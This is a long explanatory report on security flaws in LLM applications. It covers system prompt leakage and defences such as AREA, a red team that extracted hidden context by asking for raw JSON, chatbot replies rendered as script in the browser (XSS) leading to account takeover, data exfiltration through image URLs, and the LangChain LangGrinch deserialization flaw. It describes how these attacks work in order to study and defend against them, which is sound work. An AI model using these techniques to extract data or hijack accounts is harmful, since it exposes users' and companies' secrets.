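If a model gives the same instructions on every attempt, it is probably copying them from its context, since invented instructions usually vary. This test can fail when the instructions are easy to guess. A model behind an application called "Travel Planner" could guess that its job is to plan trips and tell ten users in a row the same thing. Specific details are better evidence, and the best is a detail that works, such as a valid API key. The threshold also misses some real leaks, since an application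 that leaks in three tries out of ten counts as secure.

Ogundoyin and colleagues marked each GPT as vulnerable or not based on its response, without a step for checking the text against the real instructions. Some of their 4,318 leaks may therefore be instructions the GPTs made up. Yang and colleagues used a stricter test and found similar rates on all six platforms, which suggests that made-up instructions did not inflate the figure by much.

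### Why the instruction to keep quiet loses out

To find out why defensive instructions fail, Yang and colleagues looked at attention, the calculation by which a model decides how much weight to give each earlier token when it produces the next one. They combined 10 system prompts, 100 defensive instructions and 200 attacks into 200,000 test cases for each of three small open models. For each case they computed

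*DAR* = *A*_def / (*A*_def + *A*_adv),

where *A*_def is the average attention that the reply pays to the defensive instruction and *A*_adv is the average attention it pays to the attacker's message. The ratio tended to be lower when an attack succeeded, and the difference was already there at the first token of the reply. The researchers call this attention drift.

They traced the drift to two steps in the calculation. The model first scores each earlier token by how well it fits what the model is about to write, and tokens from the latest request tend to score slightly higher than tokens from a standing rule. The softmax function then turns each score ℓ_*i* into a weight, *e*^(ℓ_*i*) / Σ_*j* *e*^(ℓ_*j*), and the exponentials widen the gap between the two groups of tokens.

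The AREA defence inserts a soft prompt directly after the defensive instruction. A soft prompt is a short series of trained vectors that the model processes like tokens, although they don't correspond to words. Training adjusts only these vectors, to make the model attend more to the defensive instruction, answer attacks with a set refusal, and reply to ordinary requests as it would without the defence.

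The researchers compared AREA with older methods on 50 system prompts from public collections, with 200 attacks per model and about 5,000 ordinary requests. Another language model graded the results from 1 to 10. These are the scores for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta:

| Defence | Leakage (lower is better) | Quality of ordinary replies | Match with the undefended application |
|---|---|---|---|
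| Defensive instruction alone | 6.14 | 7.64 | 7.32 |
| PromptKeeper, which looks for leaks in the output | 5.85 | 5.57 | 5.82 |
| PromptObfuscation, which replaces the prompt's text with trained vectors | 1.12 | 5.34 | 5.16 |
| SysVec, which replaces the text with a vector inside the model | 1.11 | 4.36 | 5.58 |
| AREA | 1.40 | 7.13 | 6.87 |

PromptObfuscation and SysVec leak slightly less than AREA because they leave no text for the model to repeat, but they make the application perform noticeably worse. AREA preserves most of the application's performance. On the other two models, it cut the leakage score from 4.73 to 1.57 and from 5.76 to 2.06. Training took about nine minutes per system prompt on a single high-end chip.

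The result doesn't quite prove that attention drift causes leaks, because AREA also trains the model to refuse, which could account for some of the improvement.

AREA held up well against an attacker who could see only the application's replies and kept revising the request. The researchers then gave the attacker an unrealistic advantage by picking the attempts whose replies were most similar to the true prompt. After 90 rounds, similarity reached about 0.67 on a scale where 1 means the same content, about the same as a plain defensive instruction had allowed in the main test. The replies by then mostly paraphrased the prompt and did not reproduce it word for word.

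AREA also requires access to the model's internals. Platform operators usually have this access, but people who build custom GPTs do not, so most of the developers whose prompts leaked could not install AREA themselves. Yang and colleagues set up three agents to test a version of AREA converted to ordinary tokens, which also reduced leakage without much loss of function.

### Answers an application should withhold

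Some applications must withhold answers. A tutoring tool should offer hints before the solution, and a quiz should hide its answer key until the student has replied. If a user gets the answer early, output confidentiality has failed, even if the system prompt stays hidden. Ogundoyin and colleagues found that 93.3 percent of the education GPTs they tested disclosed their instructions, but they did not record whether those instructions contained solutions. Yang and colleagues did not count disclosed answers separately either, so neither study gives a rate for this kind of disclosure.

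How an answer leaks depends on where the application stores it. If the answer key is in the system prompt, anyone who extracts the prompt also gets the key. If the developer uploaded the key as a file, a user may be able to get the file, as Yu and colleagues did with most of the custom GPTs they tested. Ogundoyin and colleagues note that users can download such files when a GPT's code-running option is on. A developer can prevent both kinds of leak by keeping the key on a server, where ordinary code checks the student's answer and sends the model only a right-or-wrong result.

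Leaving the answer out of the prompt doesn't help when the model can solve the problem itself. An algebra tutor can work out the solution without an answer key, so only an instruction stops it from telling the student. A student who overrides that instruction gets the solution through goal hijacking, although nothing has leaked from the hidden context.

### The dispute over harm

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* argues that "disclosure of the system prompt itself does not present the real risk", which lies in what developers put in the prompt. It advises them not to treat the prompt as a secret or use it as a security control, because an attacker can work out most of its rules just by using the application. One of its examples is a bank chatbot whose prompt contains the daily transaction limit. A customer who reads the limit gains nothing if the bank's own servers enforce it, but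 if only the model does, a customer could persuade the model to ignore it even if the prompt stays hidden.

OWASP has since widened the entry to cover the whole hidden context, not only the system prompt. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists it as hidden context exposure, eighth of ten, in the new edition, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* dates to August 2026. According to SecureFlag, which trains developers in security, exposure becomes a security matter when the context contains or reveals something that materially increases what an attacker can do. By that standard, a leaked tool description can count even if it contains no password.

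The opposing view is that system prompts are commercially valuable. Yang and colleagues call them a critical form of intellectual property and say that every prompt they obtained would help somebody clone the application. This is plausible for a custom GPT, which may consist of little more than its instructions, but it is unknown how much a copyist gains. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't measure whether a stolen prompt helps to build a working copy, and the Writesonic test was too easy to settle the question. Copying also doesn't require a leak, since other researchers have reconstructed prompts from an application's ordinary replies. The prompts of some well-known products are already public, and Serpa and colleagues point to GitHub collections that cover Cursor, Devin, Replit and more than 30 other AI products.

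Exposed credentials are a clearer harm, as the leaked Amap key shows. OWASP tells developers to keep keys in systems that the model cannot read, and following that advice would have kept this key out of the prompt. The case supports both the view that prompts should not contain secrets and the view that leaking a prompt can do harm.

The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists a flaw in EmailGPT as CVE-2024-5184. EmailGPT was a browser extension and online service that used OpenAI's models to help people write emails in Gmail. Alshehri (2024), in *CyRC Vulnerability Advisory*, reported that any user could take over the service's logic, make it disclose its built-in system prompt and have it carry out unrelated requests. He listed the consequences as loss of intellectual property, denial of service, and direct financial loss, since the owner paid OpenAI for each request.

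Of these harms, only the loss of intellectual property comes from the leak. That loss is doubtful, because the advisory links to the program's code on GitHub, where anyone could already read the built-in prompt if the code included it. The bill and the interruption result from goal hijacking and would be the same if the attacker never saw the prompt.

Later accounts make the flaw sound worse. Yang and colleagues write that it led to "unintended data disclosure", and the official description in NVD's *CVE-2024-5184 Detail* (2024) mentions the service "providing the requested data". However, neither that description nor Alshehri's advisory mentions anyone's emails. Alshehri rated the flaw's severity 6.5 out of 10, or medium, while INCIBE's *CVE-2024-5184* (2024), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists it at 9.1, or critical. A June 2024 assessment in MITRE's *Prompt Injection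 in EmailGPT* (2024) records no known exploitation. The developers never answered three attempts to contact them, and Alshehri's company, Black Duck, recommended removing the software.

The second flaw is relevant to whether a leaked prompt makes later attacks easier. In *Hijacking Windsurf*, a 2025 post on his blog Embrace The Red, Johann Rehberger says he begins with any new system by reading its system prompt to see which tools an attacker might be able to use. In the prompt for Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, he noticed a tool that could read web pages. The tool did not ask the user for approval, and a request to a web address can also send data out.

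Rehberger then showed that instructions hidden in a source code file could make the agent send secrets from the developer's computer to an outside server. Unlike the other attacks in this section, this one is an indirect injection, and the leaked prompt only helped him find the weak point. He also showed that secrets could be sent out through automatic image loading, a weakness he had already found in GitHub Copilot, without the tool he had spotted in the prompt.

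Seeing the prompt therefore saved Rehberger some searching, a real but modest advantage for an attacker. The tool would have been just as dangerous with a secret prompt, so his recommended fixes do not change the prompt. He repeated his advice about images and suggested that Windsurf ask the user before the tool contacts an untrusted server, or keep a list of sites the tool may read without asking. He reported the flaws on 30 May 2025, and the company acknowledged them but did not answer his later questions. He published about three months later, without the details of the attack, and Windsurf then told him it would work on fixes but gave no date.

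## A support assistant that disclosed internal data when asked for JSON

An application can keep its system prompt hidden and still disclose much of the rest of its hidden context. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 26 November 2026) describes how the French security company Quarkslab tested a client's customer-support assistant. It reports that the assistant refused every direct question about itself and never revealed its system prompt. When the testers asked for raw data instead of prose, however, the assistant disclosed its internal structure, its tool calls and documents written for support staff.

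The test was a red team exercise, in which a client pays specialists to attack its systems. The assistant was in pre-production, where a company tries out software before customers use it. The audit therefore shows what an attacker could have obtained if the assistant had gone live in that state.

### A change of format

The testers made more than two hundred attempts. The first 129 asked the assistant, in various ways, to reveal something about itself, and all of them failed. The testers then tried requests that required the reply to follow a specific format. The first of these failed, but the second, attempt 131, produced internal data.

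The 129 failed attempts showed only how well the system resisted questions about the assistant. If the attempts had been independent, with the same chance of success each time, the testers could have concluded with 95 percent confidence that this chance was below about 2.3 percent, since 0.977¹²⁹ ≈ 0.05. But a security test limited to such questions would have passed a system that failed on the second attempt of a different kind.

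A request that works once may fail the next time, so the testers used PyRIT, an open-source tool for attacking language models, to send series of requests. They replayed the promising ones in fresh sessions until the requests worked reliably. The model is also less likely to have invented data that recurs across sessions.

### Prose and records

JSON (JavaScript Object Notation) is a text format that programs use to exchange data. A JSON record is a set of named fields, each with a value. Suppose a library's chatbot tells a reader that *Garden Birds* is due back on 14 March. The record behind that answer might look like this:

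```json
{
  "title": "Garden Birds",
  "due": "2027-03-14",
  "renewals_left": 1,
  "fine_policy": "waive the first fine on request",
  "source": "desk handbook, page 12",
  "lookup": "get_loan(card=1042)"
}
```

The sentence and the record both answer the reader's question, but the sentence uses only two of the six fields. The record also discloses the library's policy on fines, the existence of a staff handbook, and the function that the application calls to look up a loan.

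The extra fields reach the model through tool calls. To look something up, the model writes a tool's name and arguments. The application runs the tool and adds the result to the context as text, which the model uses to write its reply. When replying in prose, the model picks out what answers the question and leaves out the rest. Nobody designed this selection as a security control, and a user can remove it by asking for the raw data. In El Yadini's example, the same question about an insurance claim gets an ordinary answer when the reply is in prose and the tool's raw output when it is in JSON.

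Control over the output format therefore caused the disclosure in the Quarkslab test, because the format determined how much internal data the model put in its reply. In the image attacks that Rehberger documented, the reply's markup instead carried private data to the attacker's server.

### What an outsider learns

The assistant consisted of several specialized agents and a router that chose which one handled each message. An outsider who sees a list of the agents can learn how the company divides its support work and which agent can do something valuable. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* gives the example of a chatbot whose system prompt contains the internal code for a premium customer tier and the name of the agent that serves that tier. An attacker who learns the code can pose as a premium customer, but only if the application accepts what the user types as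 proof of status instead of checking the logged-in account.

The tool calls showed which functions the assistant could run, and the arguments showed what information each function needed. In another of SecureFlag's examples, an attacker who obtains such descriptions learns which tools to target in later attacks, despite getting no password and breaking no policy. Arguments may also reveal how a company identifies a customer or a claim. These details are of little use to an attacker if the server checks every call against the user's rights.

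The assistant also disclosed the output of its safety classifier, a program that labels text as acceptable or suspicious. An attacker can learn very little from a refusal alone about what triggered it. The labels can show which attempts the classifier flagged and which it let through, so the attacker can work out the filtering rules more easily.

The retrieved documents were probably the most serious loss. They came with metadata, such as titles and sources, which can show an outsider what else the company has on file. Once the testers had found a format that worked, they needed only a small script to collect the knowledge base subject by subject. The knowledge base included internal procedures for support staff, from which an outsider could learn what staff check before approving a request and what to say to get one approved.

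El Yadini does not list passwords or other customers' records among the disclosed data. SecureFlag rates this kind of exposure from informational, when the context holds no secrets or security rules, to critical, when it holds credentials or the application relies on the context staying secret to control access. The Quarkslab findings fall somewhere between the two, depending on what the procedures contained and whether the systems behind the tools checked permissions.

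### Guarding the question and guarding the answer

The assistant's guardrail was an instruction in the system prompt. El Yadini writes that such a guardrail "reads the question, not the answer". This is shorthand, because the same model follows the instruction and writes the reply, and no separate program reads the question or the answer. In effect, the instruction specified which questions the model should refuse, including questions about the assistant's own workings. It did not cover a question about an insurance claim, so the model answered in the format the user wanted, and no later step removed the internal data from the answer.

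The successful requests combined a format with a subject the assistant was meant to discuss. The format alone did not bypass the guardrail. Some early attempts used formatting tricks to get at the system prompt, and the assistant refused those too.

Training a model to follow the instruction hierarchy might not help much with such requests, because the model still follows user instructions that fit the developer's purpose. A request for JSON can look like one of these, and in many applications it is. The harm depends on what information is in the context when the model complies.

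It is difficult to predict from a question's wording whether the reply will be safe, because the same question can lead to a safe or an unsafe reply depending on which documents and tool results the application has added. Checking the answer before the user receives it avoids the need to anticipate every way of asking.

Quarkslab's published demonstration has no such check. Its server returns the model's output unchanged, so whoever reads it learns things the company meant to keep internal. The same design can do more damage when a browser acts on the output, as in Quarkslab's *From prompt to pwned*, an audit of a medical chatbot.

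### The laboratory copy

To protect the client's confidentiality, Quarkslab demonstrated the flaw on a copy of the assistant, set at an invented health insurer called MediFail Health. The copy has a router, five agents, four tools, a safety classifier, a guardrail in the system prompt and a knowledge base of four fictional procedures. It runs on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, because Quarkslab did not know which model the client used.

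El Yadini describes the copy as simpler than the real target and says that it shows the mechanism, not the success rates. The copy shows that these components, combined this way, are enough to produce the leak, but not how often the client's assistant would have leaked or how a different model would have behaved. Quarkslab built the copy to reproduce a flaw it had already found, so the demonstration is not evidence that the flaw is common. The 129 failed attempts come from the real engagement, while the example replies come from the copy.

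### Whether the framework was at fault

The client's assistant was built with LangChain, an open-source framework that connects language models to tools, document searches and other agents. The testers inferred this from a prefix in the assistant's answers that LangChain gives to its run identifiers. El Yadini compares LangChain to a messenger pigeon that carries data between the model and the other components, and argues that the framework was not to blame.

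The argument is convincing for this leak because the application's developer decides which documents and tool results reach the model and what the server sends back to the user. An application written without a framework would leak in the same way if its developer made the same choices. LangChain has had flaws of its own, such as one in how it stores and reloads objects, which the security company Cyata described and LangChain's maintainers patched. But the maintainers could not write a similar patch for this leak, because they can't decide which of a company's procedures its customers may read.

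A framework can still encourage a weak design, for example if its simplest option gives the model everything a tool returns. That would be a reason to change the default settings, but the developer would still have to decide which fields each user should see.

### Whether only output filtering works

El Yadini also claims that filtering the output is the only reliable fix. The audit supports this as a criticism of guardrails that depend on the user's question. An output filter could have blocked replies containing tool names, run identifiers or document metadata, however the user phrased the request.

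An output filter can only block what it can detect, however. Tool names and identifiers are easy to find because they are fixed strings. A staff procedure is ordinary prose, which a model can summarise, translate or turn into a table, so a search for the original wording finds nothing. At SaTML, attackers got secrets past output filters by having the models write them in unexpected forms. Blocking all JSON would stop the format used here but miss the same facts in a bulleted list. Output filtering is therefore weakest for the internal procedures, which may be the part of the leak most useful to an outsider.

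Constrained decoding would not solve this problem either. A schema can limit every reply to a single text field for the customer's answer, but the model could still write the whole internal record in that field.

Keeping internal data out of the context is a stronger protection because it doesn't depend on recognising the data later. Eric (2026), in *Hidden Context Exposure*, an article on a Taiwanese site for IT professionals, points out that a model has no access to data the application never put in its request. Once the data is there, the model may include it in the reply. The context is "hidden" only in the sense that the interface does not display it, and this does not keep it confidential.

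Some of the leaked data probably didn't need to be in the context. An application can act on a classifier's verdict without showing it to the model that writes the reply. A tool can return only the fields the customer is allowed to see. In the library example, the tool would return the title and due date, so a reader who asked for JSON would get only those two fields.

The application should search only the documents that the user may read. A typical application converts the user's question into a list of numbers, finds the passages whose numbers are most similar, and adds the highest-ranked ones to the context. If it excludes documents the user may not read before this ranking, the search cannot bring a staff procedure into a customer's conversation, so no request for a different format can extract it from there.

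Removing forbidden passages after the ranking but before the model sees them would also keep them secret, but it would make the answers worse. If the search returns five passages and all five are for staff only, the model receives none, even if the sixth would have answered the customer's question.

A drawback of these measures is that the assistant may need a staff procedure to give a good answer, for instance to tell a customer which form a claim requires. The company would then have to write a version for customers or move the decision into ordinary code. The check also depends on correct permissions, so it won't block a procedure mistakenly marked as public.

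El Yadini's "only" is therefore too strong, but output filtering is useful for internal information that has to stay in the context, such as the descriptions a model needs to call tools. SecureFlag advises developers to expose only the tools and parameters that each task needs, to keep access rules out of the descriptions, and to enforce permissions in a separate system. It also recommends response filtering and rate limits. Rate limits would slow down a script that collects a knowledge base one subject at a time.

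## A medical chatbot whose replies ran as code in the browser

The support assistant's JSON replies did harm by exposing information to people who read them, but a reply can also do harm when a browser runs it as code. Norak (2026) describes another Quarkslab red team exercise, in which a web page ran part of a medical chatbot's reply as a program. This allowed the testers, who started with an ordinary account, to take control of the whole platform.

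This assistant was already in production. To protect the client, Norak demonstrates the attack on a laboratory copy called FailMed AI, which has a chat window, a medical history page and a small patient database. The original model is no longer available, so the copy uses a custom model that reproduces the behaviour the testers found. Like the copy of the support assistant, it shows how the attack works but not how often it succeeds.

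### Text, markup and script

A web page reaches the browser as a string of characters. Some are text to display, and others are HTML markup, which tells the browser, for example, that a passage is a heading or where to put an image. A page can also contain script, which is code that the browser runs. Script can change what the page shows, read data that the browser stores for that website, and send requests to the website's server as the logged-in user.

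The browser recognises markup by certain characters, such as angle brackets. To show a visitor's words as plain text, a site uses output encoding, which replaces those characters with codes that the browser displays as the original characters but does not treat as markup. Because output encoding follows fixed rules, a developer can reliably mark a passage as only data for a browser, which is not possible with a language model.

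If a site skips this step, an attacker can submit script that runs in the browsers of other people who view the page. This attack is called cross-site scripting (XSS). OWASP's *Cross Site Scripting Prevention Cheat Sheet* calls the name a misnomer left over from early versions. The browser cannot distinguish the attacker's script from the site's own, so it gives both the same access.

That access often includes the session cookie. When a user logs in, the server gives the browser this small piece of data, which contains a unique identifier, and the browser attaches it to almost every later request to that site, as the programming tutorial javascript.info explains. The server uses the identifier to recognise the user, so anyone who obtains a copy of the cookie can usually send requests as that user without knowing the password.

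### From a chat reply to an administrator's account

The medical assistant let users send a very large number of messages, so the testers could run Spikee, a tool that sends prepared attacks to a language model. They looked through the replies for misbehaviour and noticed that the chatbot would add an image to its reply if the user's message told it to. The page then displayed the image because it treated the reply as markup.

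The testers next got the chatbot to answer a health question and add HTML containing a script, which the browser ran. Controlling the format of the reply therefore let them control what the browser did.

The missing safeguard was output encoding. With it, the attacker could still have made the chatbot write the same characters, but the browser would have displayed them as harmless text. Encoding everything would also disable the bold type and lists that chat applications usually use. To keep these, a developer can use a sanitiser, which removes only dangerous markup. OWASP recommends DOMPurify and warns that changing the text after sanitising it can undo the protection. The laboratory copy's page uses React, a framework that displays strings as plain text by default, so its code must bypass that default somewhere.

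A content security policy (CSP) could have stopped the script even on a page that accepted the markup. A CSP is a set of rules that the server sends with the page about which scripts, images and other resources the browser may load. Norak attributes the script's success to the lack of a proper policy. Under a strict one, the attacker could still have changed how the reply looked, for instance by adding a false notice with a link, but could not have run code. OWASP recommends a CSP only as an additional layer, because developers easily make mistakes when writing one.

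At this point the script ran only in the testers' own conversation and could read only their own session cookie, which they already had. Two more mistakes made the attack useful.

One problem was that scripts could read the cookie, because the medical application did not set HttpOnly, a flag that makes the browser hide a cookie from scripts. Microsoft introduced the flag in 2002, and all modern browsers support it, according to OWASP's *HttpOnly*. The cookie held a JSON Web Token, a signed record of who the user is. The signature prevents people from altering the token but not from copying it.

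With HttpOnly set, the attacker could not have used a victim's session on another computer. But the script could still have sent requests from the victim's page, and the browser would have attached the cookie, so the attacker could have acted as the victim while the page stayed open. The cookie also lacked the standard Secure and SameSite flags, which limit the connections and requests on which the browser sends it. They would not have prevented this theft, because the script was running on the site itself.

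The other mistake let the testers reach another user's browser. The application had no share button, but every conversation had its own web address with a predictable identifier. The server never checked whether the person requesting a conversation owned it, so any logged-in user could open any conversation. This flaw is called an insecure direct object reference. In a medical application, it seriously compromises privacy even without the script, and fixing the chatbot's replies would not have removed it.

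An attacker could now plant the script in a reply in their own conversation and send the conversation's address to another user. When that user opened it, the page displayed the saved reply and the script ran. The script sent the user's session cookie to the attacker's server, which let the attacker use the application as that person. A doctor's session gave access to patients' records, and an administrator's gave access to the entire platform.

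An ownership check would have stopped most other people from opening the attacker's conversation. The attacker would then have needed to persuade victims to send the malicious message to the chatbot themselves, which is harder than getting them to open a link. But Norak mentions administrators who review flagged conversations. The check would have to make an exception for them, so if the attacker's conversation was flagged, its code might still have run in an administrator's browser.

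This is a good reason to start with how the page displays replies, as Quarkslab recommends. The company advises the client to treat the model as untrusted and validate and encode every response, then add a strict CSP and proper checks on who may open a conversation. Its recommendations do not mention the cookie flags, although the article identifies the missing flags as a weakness.

A flaw in Lenovo's customer-service chatbot shows why an ownership check may not be enough. Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) describes how researchers used a single message of about 400 characters to make the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, produce a reply with active content. Lenovo's server saved the reply in the conversation history. If the customer then asked for a human, the browser of a support agent, who was authorized to open the conversation, loaded the history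 and sent the agent's session cookie to the attacker.

With the cookie, an attacker could have logged in to the support system as the agent and possibly read other customers' chats. The researchers also thought it might be possible to run commands on Lenovo's systems, but they did not try. Lenovo acknowledged the flaw and said it had taken corrective action.

### The DeepSeek account takeover

In late November 2024, Johann Rehberger found that the website of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek also ran script from its chatbot's replies. Embrace The Red's *DeepSeek AI* describes how he discovered the flaw by asking the chatbot for examples of cross-site scripting. His message contained no script, but the chatbot listed some examples in its reply, and his browser ran one of them.

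Rehberger used the site's document upload to turn this into an attack on another user. He showed that a text file could contain instructions that made the chatbot write a script into its reply. If a user uploaded such a file for analysis, the script would run in that user's browser and could read the token that kept them logged in. Rehberger had already established that an attacker needed only this token to take over the session. His demonstration only displayed the token on the screen, but he noted that an attacker could easily make the script send it to another server.

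He could not find a dedicated way to report security flaws, so he used the app's contact form. He exchanged a few messages with DeepSeek, which fixed the problem a day later. He does not say in his account what the company changed.

The medical assistant and DeepSeek both displayed model output as active content, and in both cases an attacker could take over an account. The medical case was a direct injection, while the DeepSeek takeover was indirect, through a document that the victim uploaded.

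*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) classifies the DeepSeek case as reflected cross-site scripting, in which the script appears in the immediate response to a request. The DeepSeek script could affect only people who uploaded the attacker's file. In stored cross-site scripting, which occurred at the medical company and at Lenovo, the site saves the script and later shows it to another user, who may have more privileges.

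The difference also determines which safeguards would have helped. Checking who owns a conversation would not have protected DeepSeek's users, because the script ran in their own conversations. The HttpOnly flag would not have helped either, because it applies only to cookies and DeepSeek kept the login token in the browser's local storage, where scripts on the site can read it. Output encoding would have stopped the attack in both applications.

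### How an image carries data out

Quarkslab's testers could get medical data out of a conversation even before they found a way to run script. They needed only an image.

To display an image, a browser requests it from the server at the image's address. That address can include extra text. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly record the full addresses that browsers request. The image leaks that Rehberger found in eleven products worked this way. In the medical application, the address could carry a summary of the patient's medical history, and the patient would not have to click anything.

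The attacker would first have had to trick a patient into sending the malicious message, so that the conversation contained the patient's data instead of the attacker's. Blocking scripts does not prevent this kind of leak because images are ordinary markup, so the page must also control which images it loads.

An ordinary link can carry data in the same way, but only if the user clicks it. Some messaging programs remove this protection by fetching the linked page to show a preview. PromptArmor, a security company, warns that when an AI agent replies through such a program, the data can leak as soon as the message appears. According to Rehberger, Amazon dealt with a leak of this type in Q for Business, its workplace assistant, by no longer making links clickable.

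Blocking images altogether is reliable but removes a useful feature. Microsoft did this for Bing Chat in May 2023 with a CSP. Allowing images only from a list of trusted websites is less restrictive, but it works only if an attacker cannot receive data at any site on the list. Willison (2026) describes two products where this condition failed. The email assistant Superhuman trusted a Google domain that hosts forms, which an attacker could use to collect data. Salesforce's list included a domain whose registration had expired, and researchers registered it themselves. The researchers exploited both flaws through indirect injections, and both companies fixed them.

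OpenAI checks the complete address instead of the website. ChatGPT automatically loads an address only if the company's web crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, has already found it on the public web. The crawler is unlikely to have found an address that contains a patient's medical summary. If the crawler hasn't found an address, ChatGPT looks for another source or warns the user before opening it.

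OpenAI had introduced an earlier check in December 2023, but for a time it was missing from the company's phone and Mac apps. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger calls the newer method a significant improvement but doesn't consider the problem solved. For example, he sees a risk that some of the company's developers may not know about the protection and may leave it out of a new product.

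### An old flaw with a new way in

The medical case was partly an ordinary web flaw. Cross-site scripting is much older than today's language models, and the safeguards missing from the medical application were standard long before it had a chatbot. Microsoft's *Why XSS still matters* (2025) reports that the company still receives a steady stream of such flaws, including some in newly deployed applications. In a tally by the security researcher Scott Helme, cross-site scripting ranked first among the top software weaknesses of 2025, with 7,303 vulnerabilities, followed by SQL injection with 3,758.

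Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian largely agree. They examined eight kinds of attack in which an attacker uses a model to influence other software, such as a browser or database, and concluded that the model usually does not create the underlying flaw.

The objection is right that the repair belongs in how the application handles replies. Encoding the replies protects the page whatever the model writes, but a model that avoids writing script most of the time would still leave the page vulnerable.

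But the model changes how untrusted input reaches the page. In classic cross-site scripting, the attacker submits the script, so the site may catch it on arrival. With a chatbot, the attacker can submit an ordinary sentence that causes the model to write the script. A filter that searched Rehberger's first message to DeepSeek for code would have found none. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) draws the same distinction between script an attacker injects directly and script a model generates.

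The chatbot also makes it easier to overlook that the text is untrusted. A developer who would always encode a stranger's comment before displaying it may trust a reply from the company's own server. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* advises developers to treat the model as any other user, because prompts can control what a model writes, so passing its output to other software gives users indirect access to that software. How often developers make this mistake is unknown, since all three cases here come from researchers who were looking for flaws.

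Microsoft (2026) argues that preventing cross-site scripting requires treating untrusted data as data rather than code at every step of displaying a page. For a chatbot that keeps a history, this also applies to the screens where doctors, support agents and administrators later read the conversation.

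## A LangChain flaw that treated model output as a trusted object

In the medical chatbot case, a browser ran part of the model's reply as code. LangChain, the framework behind the support assistant that disclosed its raw JSON, had a flaw that could cause it to treat part of a model's reply as one of its own objects. An attacker could use this flaw to obtain passwords and keys that had never been in the model's context.

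Yarden Porat, a researcher at Cyata, reported the flaw on 4 December 2025 and named it LangGrinch, according to *LangChain core vulnerability allows prompt injection and data exposure* (Paganini, 2025). LangChain's maintainers published it as CVE-2025-68664 on 23 December, along with a fix, and awarded Porat $4,000. The project's previous rewards had not exceeded $125, according to Cyata (2025). The support assistant's leak had a different cause and would also have occurred in a patched version of LangChain.

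### How a program saves an object

Serialization turns an object that a program holds in memory, such as a conversation with its messages and settings, into text that the program can save or send. Deserialization rebuilds the object from that text.

Suppose a caretaker sets up the board from a club notebook that also contains the players' remarks about the game. The club agrees that a line starting with a star is an instruction to the caretaker and any other line is a remark. This works until a player writes a remark that starts with a star, and the caretaker follows it. To prevent this, whoever writes in the notebook can do what programmers call escaping, and put quotation marks around any such remark so that the caretaker knows not to act on it.

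LangChain's saved text consists of named fields, like a JSON record. One reserved field name marks a group of fields as a LangChain object, and a group without it is ordinary data. The code that wrote the text failed to escape ordinary data that contained the reserved name. When LangChain read the text back, it treated that data as one of its own objects and built whatever the data described.

Porat had been examining the code that reads saved objects, because attackers often target deserialization. The mistake was a missing step in the code that writes them. He says the gap had gone unnoticed for two and a half years, and that it is "easier to spot something wrong than to notice something missing".

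### From a message to an object

LangChain stores a model's reply as an object that contains the text and structured fields, such as extra arguments and metadata about the reply. The model's output can influence what goes into these fields. In an attack, a direct or indirect injection leads the model to produce data that carries the reserved marker, and the data ends up in one of the fields. When the application streams the reply to the user's screen or writes it to a log, LangChain serializes the reply without escaping the marker. When LangChain later deserializes the result, it builds the attacker's object.

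LangChain's advisory, which GCVE's *GHSA-C67J-W6G6-Q2CM* (2025) reproduces, describes this as the most common route. It lists twelve affected uses of the framework, including streaming, logging, conversation history and caches. Some are vulnerable even without harmful model output, because the application loads documents or settings that an outsider may have written.

Cyata writes that a single text prompt can set off the whole sequence, but there is less evidence for the first step, getting the model to produce the attacker's data, than for the rest. The worked example in LangChain's advisory passes that data directly to the serialization code, without a model. Neither the advisory nor Porat's account reports how often a prompt gets a model to put the required data in the right field. That rate probably varies with the model and with how the application fills those fields.

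LangGrinch combines two weaknesses that researchers had counted separately. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025) examined known flaws in LLM software and found 98 specific to language models. Of these, 28 came from unsafe deserialization when a program loads a model, and 24 from failing to check model output. In the deserialization cases, the danger is in a file that someone chooses to load. With LangGrinch, an application could create the dangerous text itself from a model's reply, then treat it as trusted because it came from the application's own code.

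### What the attacker could obtain

The most serious proven consequence was the disclosure of secrets in environment variables. Environment variables are named values that a program receives from the operating system when it starts, and developers often use them to store API keys and passwords.

LangChain's format includes a placeholder for secrets, so that a program can save an object that needs a key without writing the key into the saved text. When LangChain read the placeholder, it could look up the real value in the environment, and before the patch this lookup was on by default. An attacker could therefore include a placeholder in their data to make LangChain fetch a secret and put it in the rebuilt object. If the application then added that object to the conversation history, the model could repeat the secret to the attacker.

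OWASP recommends the common precaution of keeping keys where the model cannot read them, and an environment variable meets that description. An attacker might still have obtained a key stored there if the application used a vulnerable version of LangChain, because the framework had access to it.

The flaw also let an attacker create objects with settings they chose. Even before the patch, LangChain would build only objects from an approved list. Most of these do nothing when created, but a few have side effects, such as contacting another computer or opening a file. Porat found one that would send a secret from the environment to a server the attacker chose. An attacker could use it without seeing the application's replies.

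A content security policy would not stop this request because the application's server makes it, whereas the victim's browser made the requests in the image leaks that Rehberger found.

An attacker might also be able to run code, but this is less certain. One kind of object on the approved list holds a template, a text with gaps for the program to fill in, and one of the template formats can run code when the program fills the gaps. Porat could create the object but found no way to make LangChain fill in the template just by loading it, so an attacker would need the application to do that in a later step. Porat suspects that a more direct route to code execution exists, but he had not confirmed one when he published.

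Some later descriptions are less careful. Red Hat's notice, *CVE-2025-68664*, states that the flaw "allows remote attackers to achieve arbitrary code execution", but Porat had shown only that this could happen if the application took the further step.

### How the score reaches 9.3

The flaw has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, rated critical, under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An analyst rates eight components of a flaw, and a formula combines the ratings into a score. FIRST, the non-profit organisation that owns CVSS, publishes the formula and the value of each rating. GitHub, the code-hosting company that issued the official record, chose the ratings below, which appear in MITRE's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025).

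| Component | Rating | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
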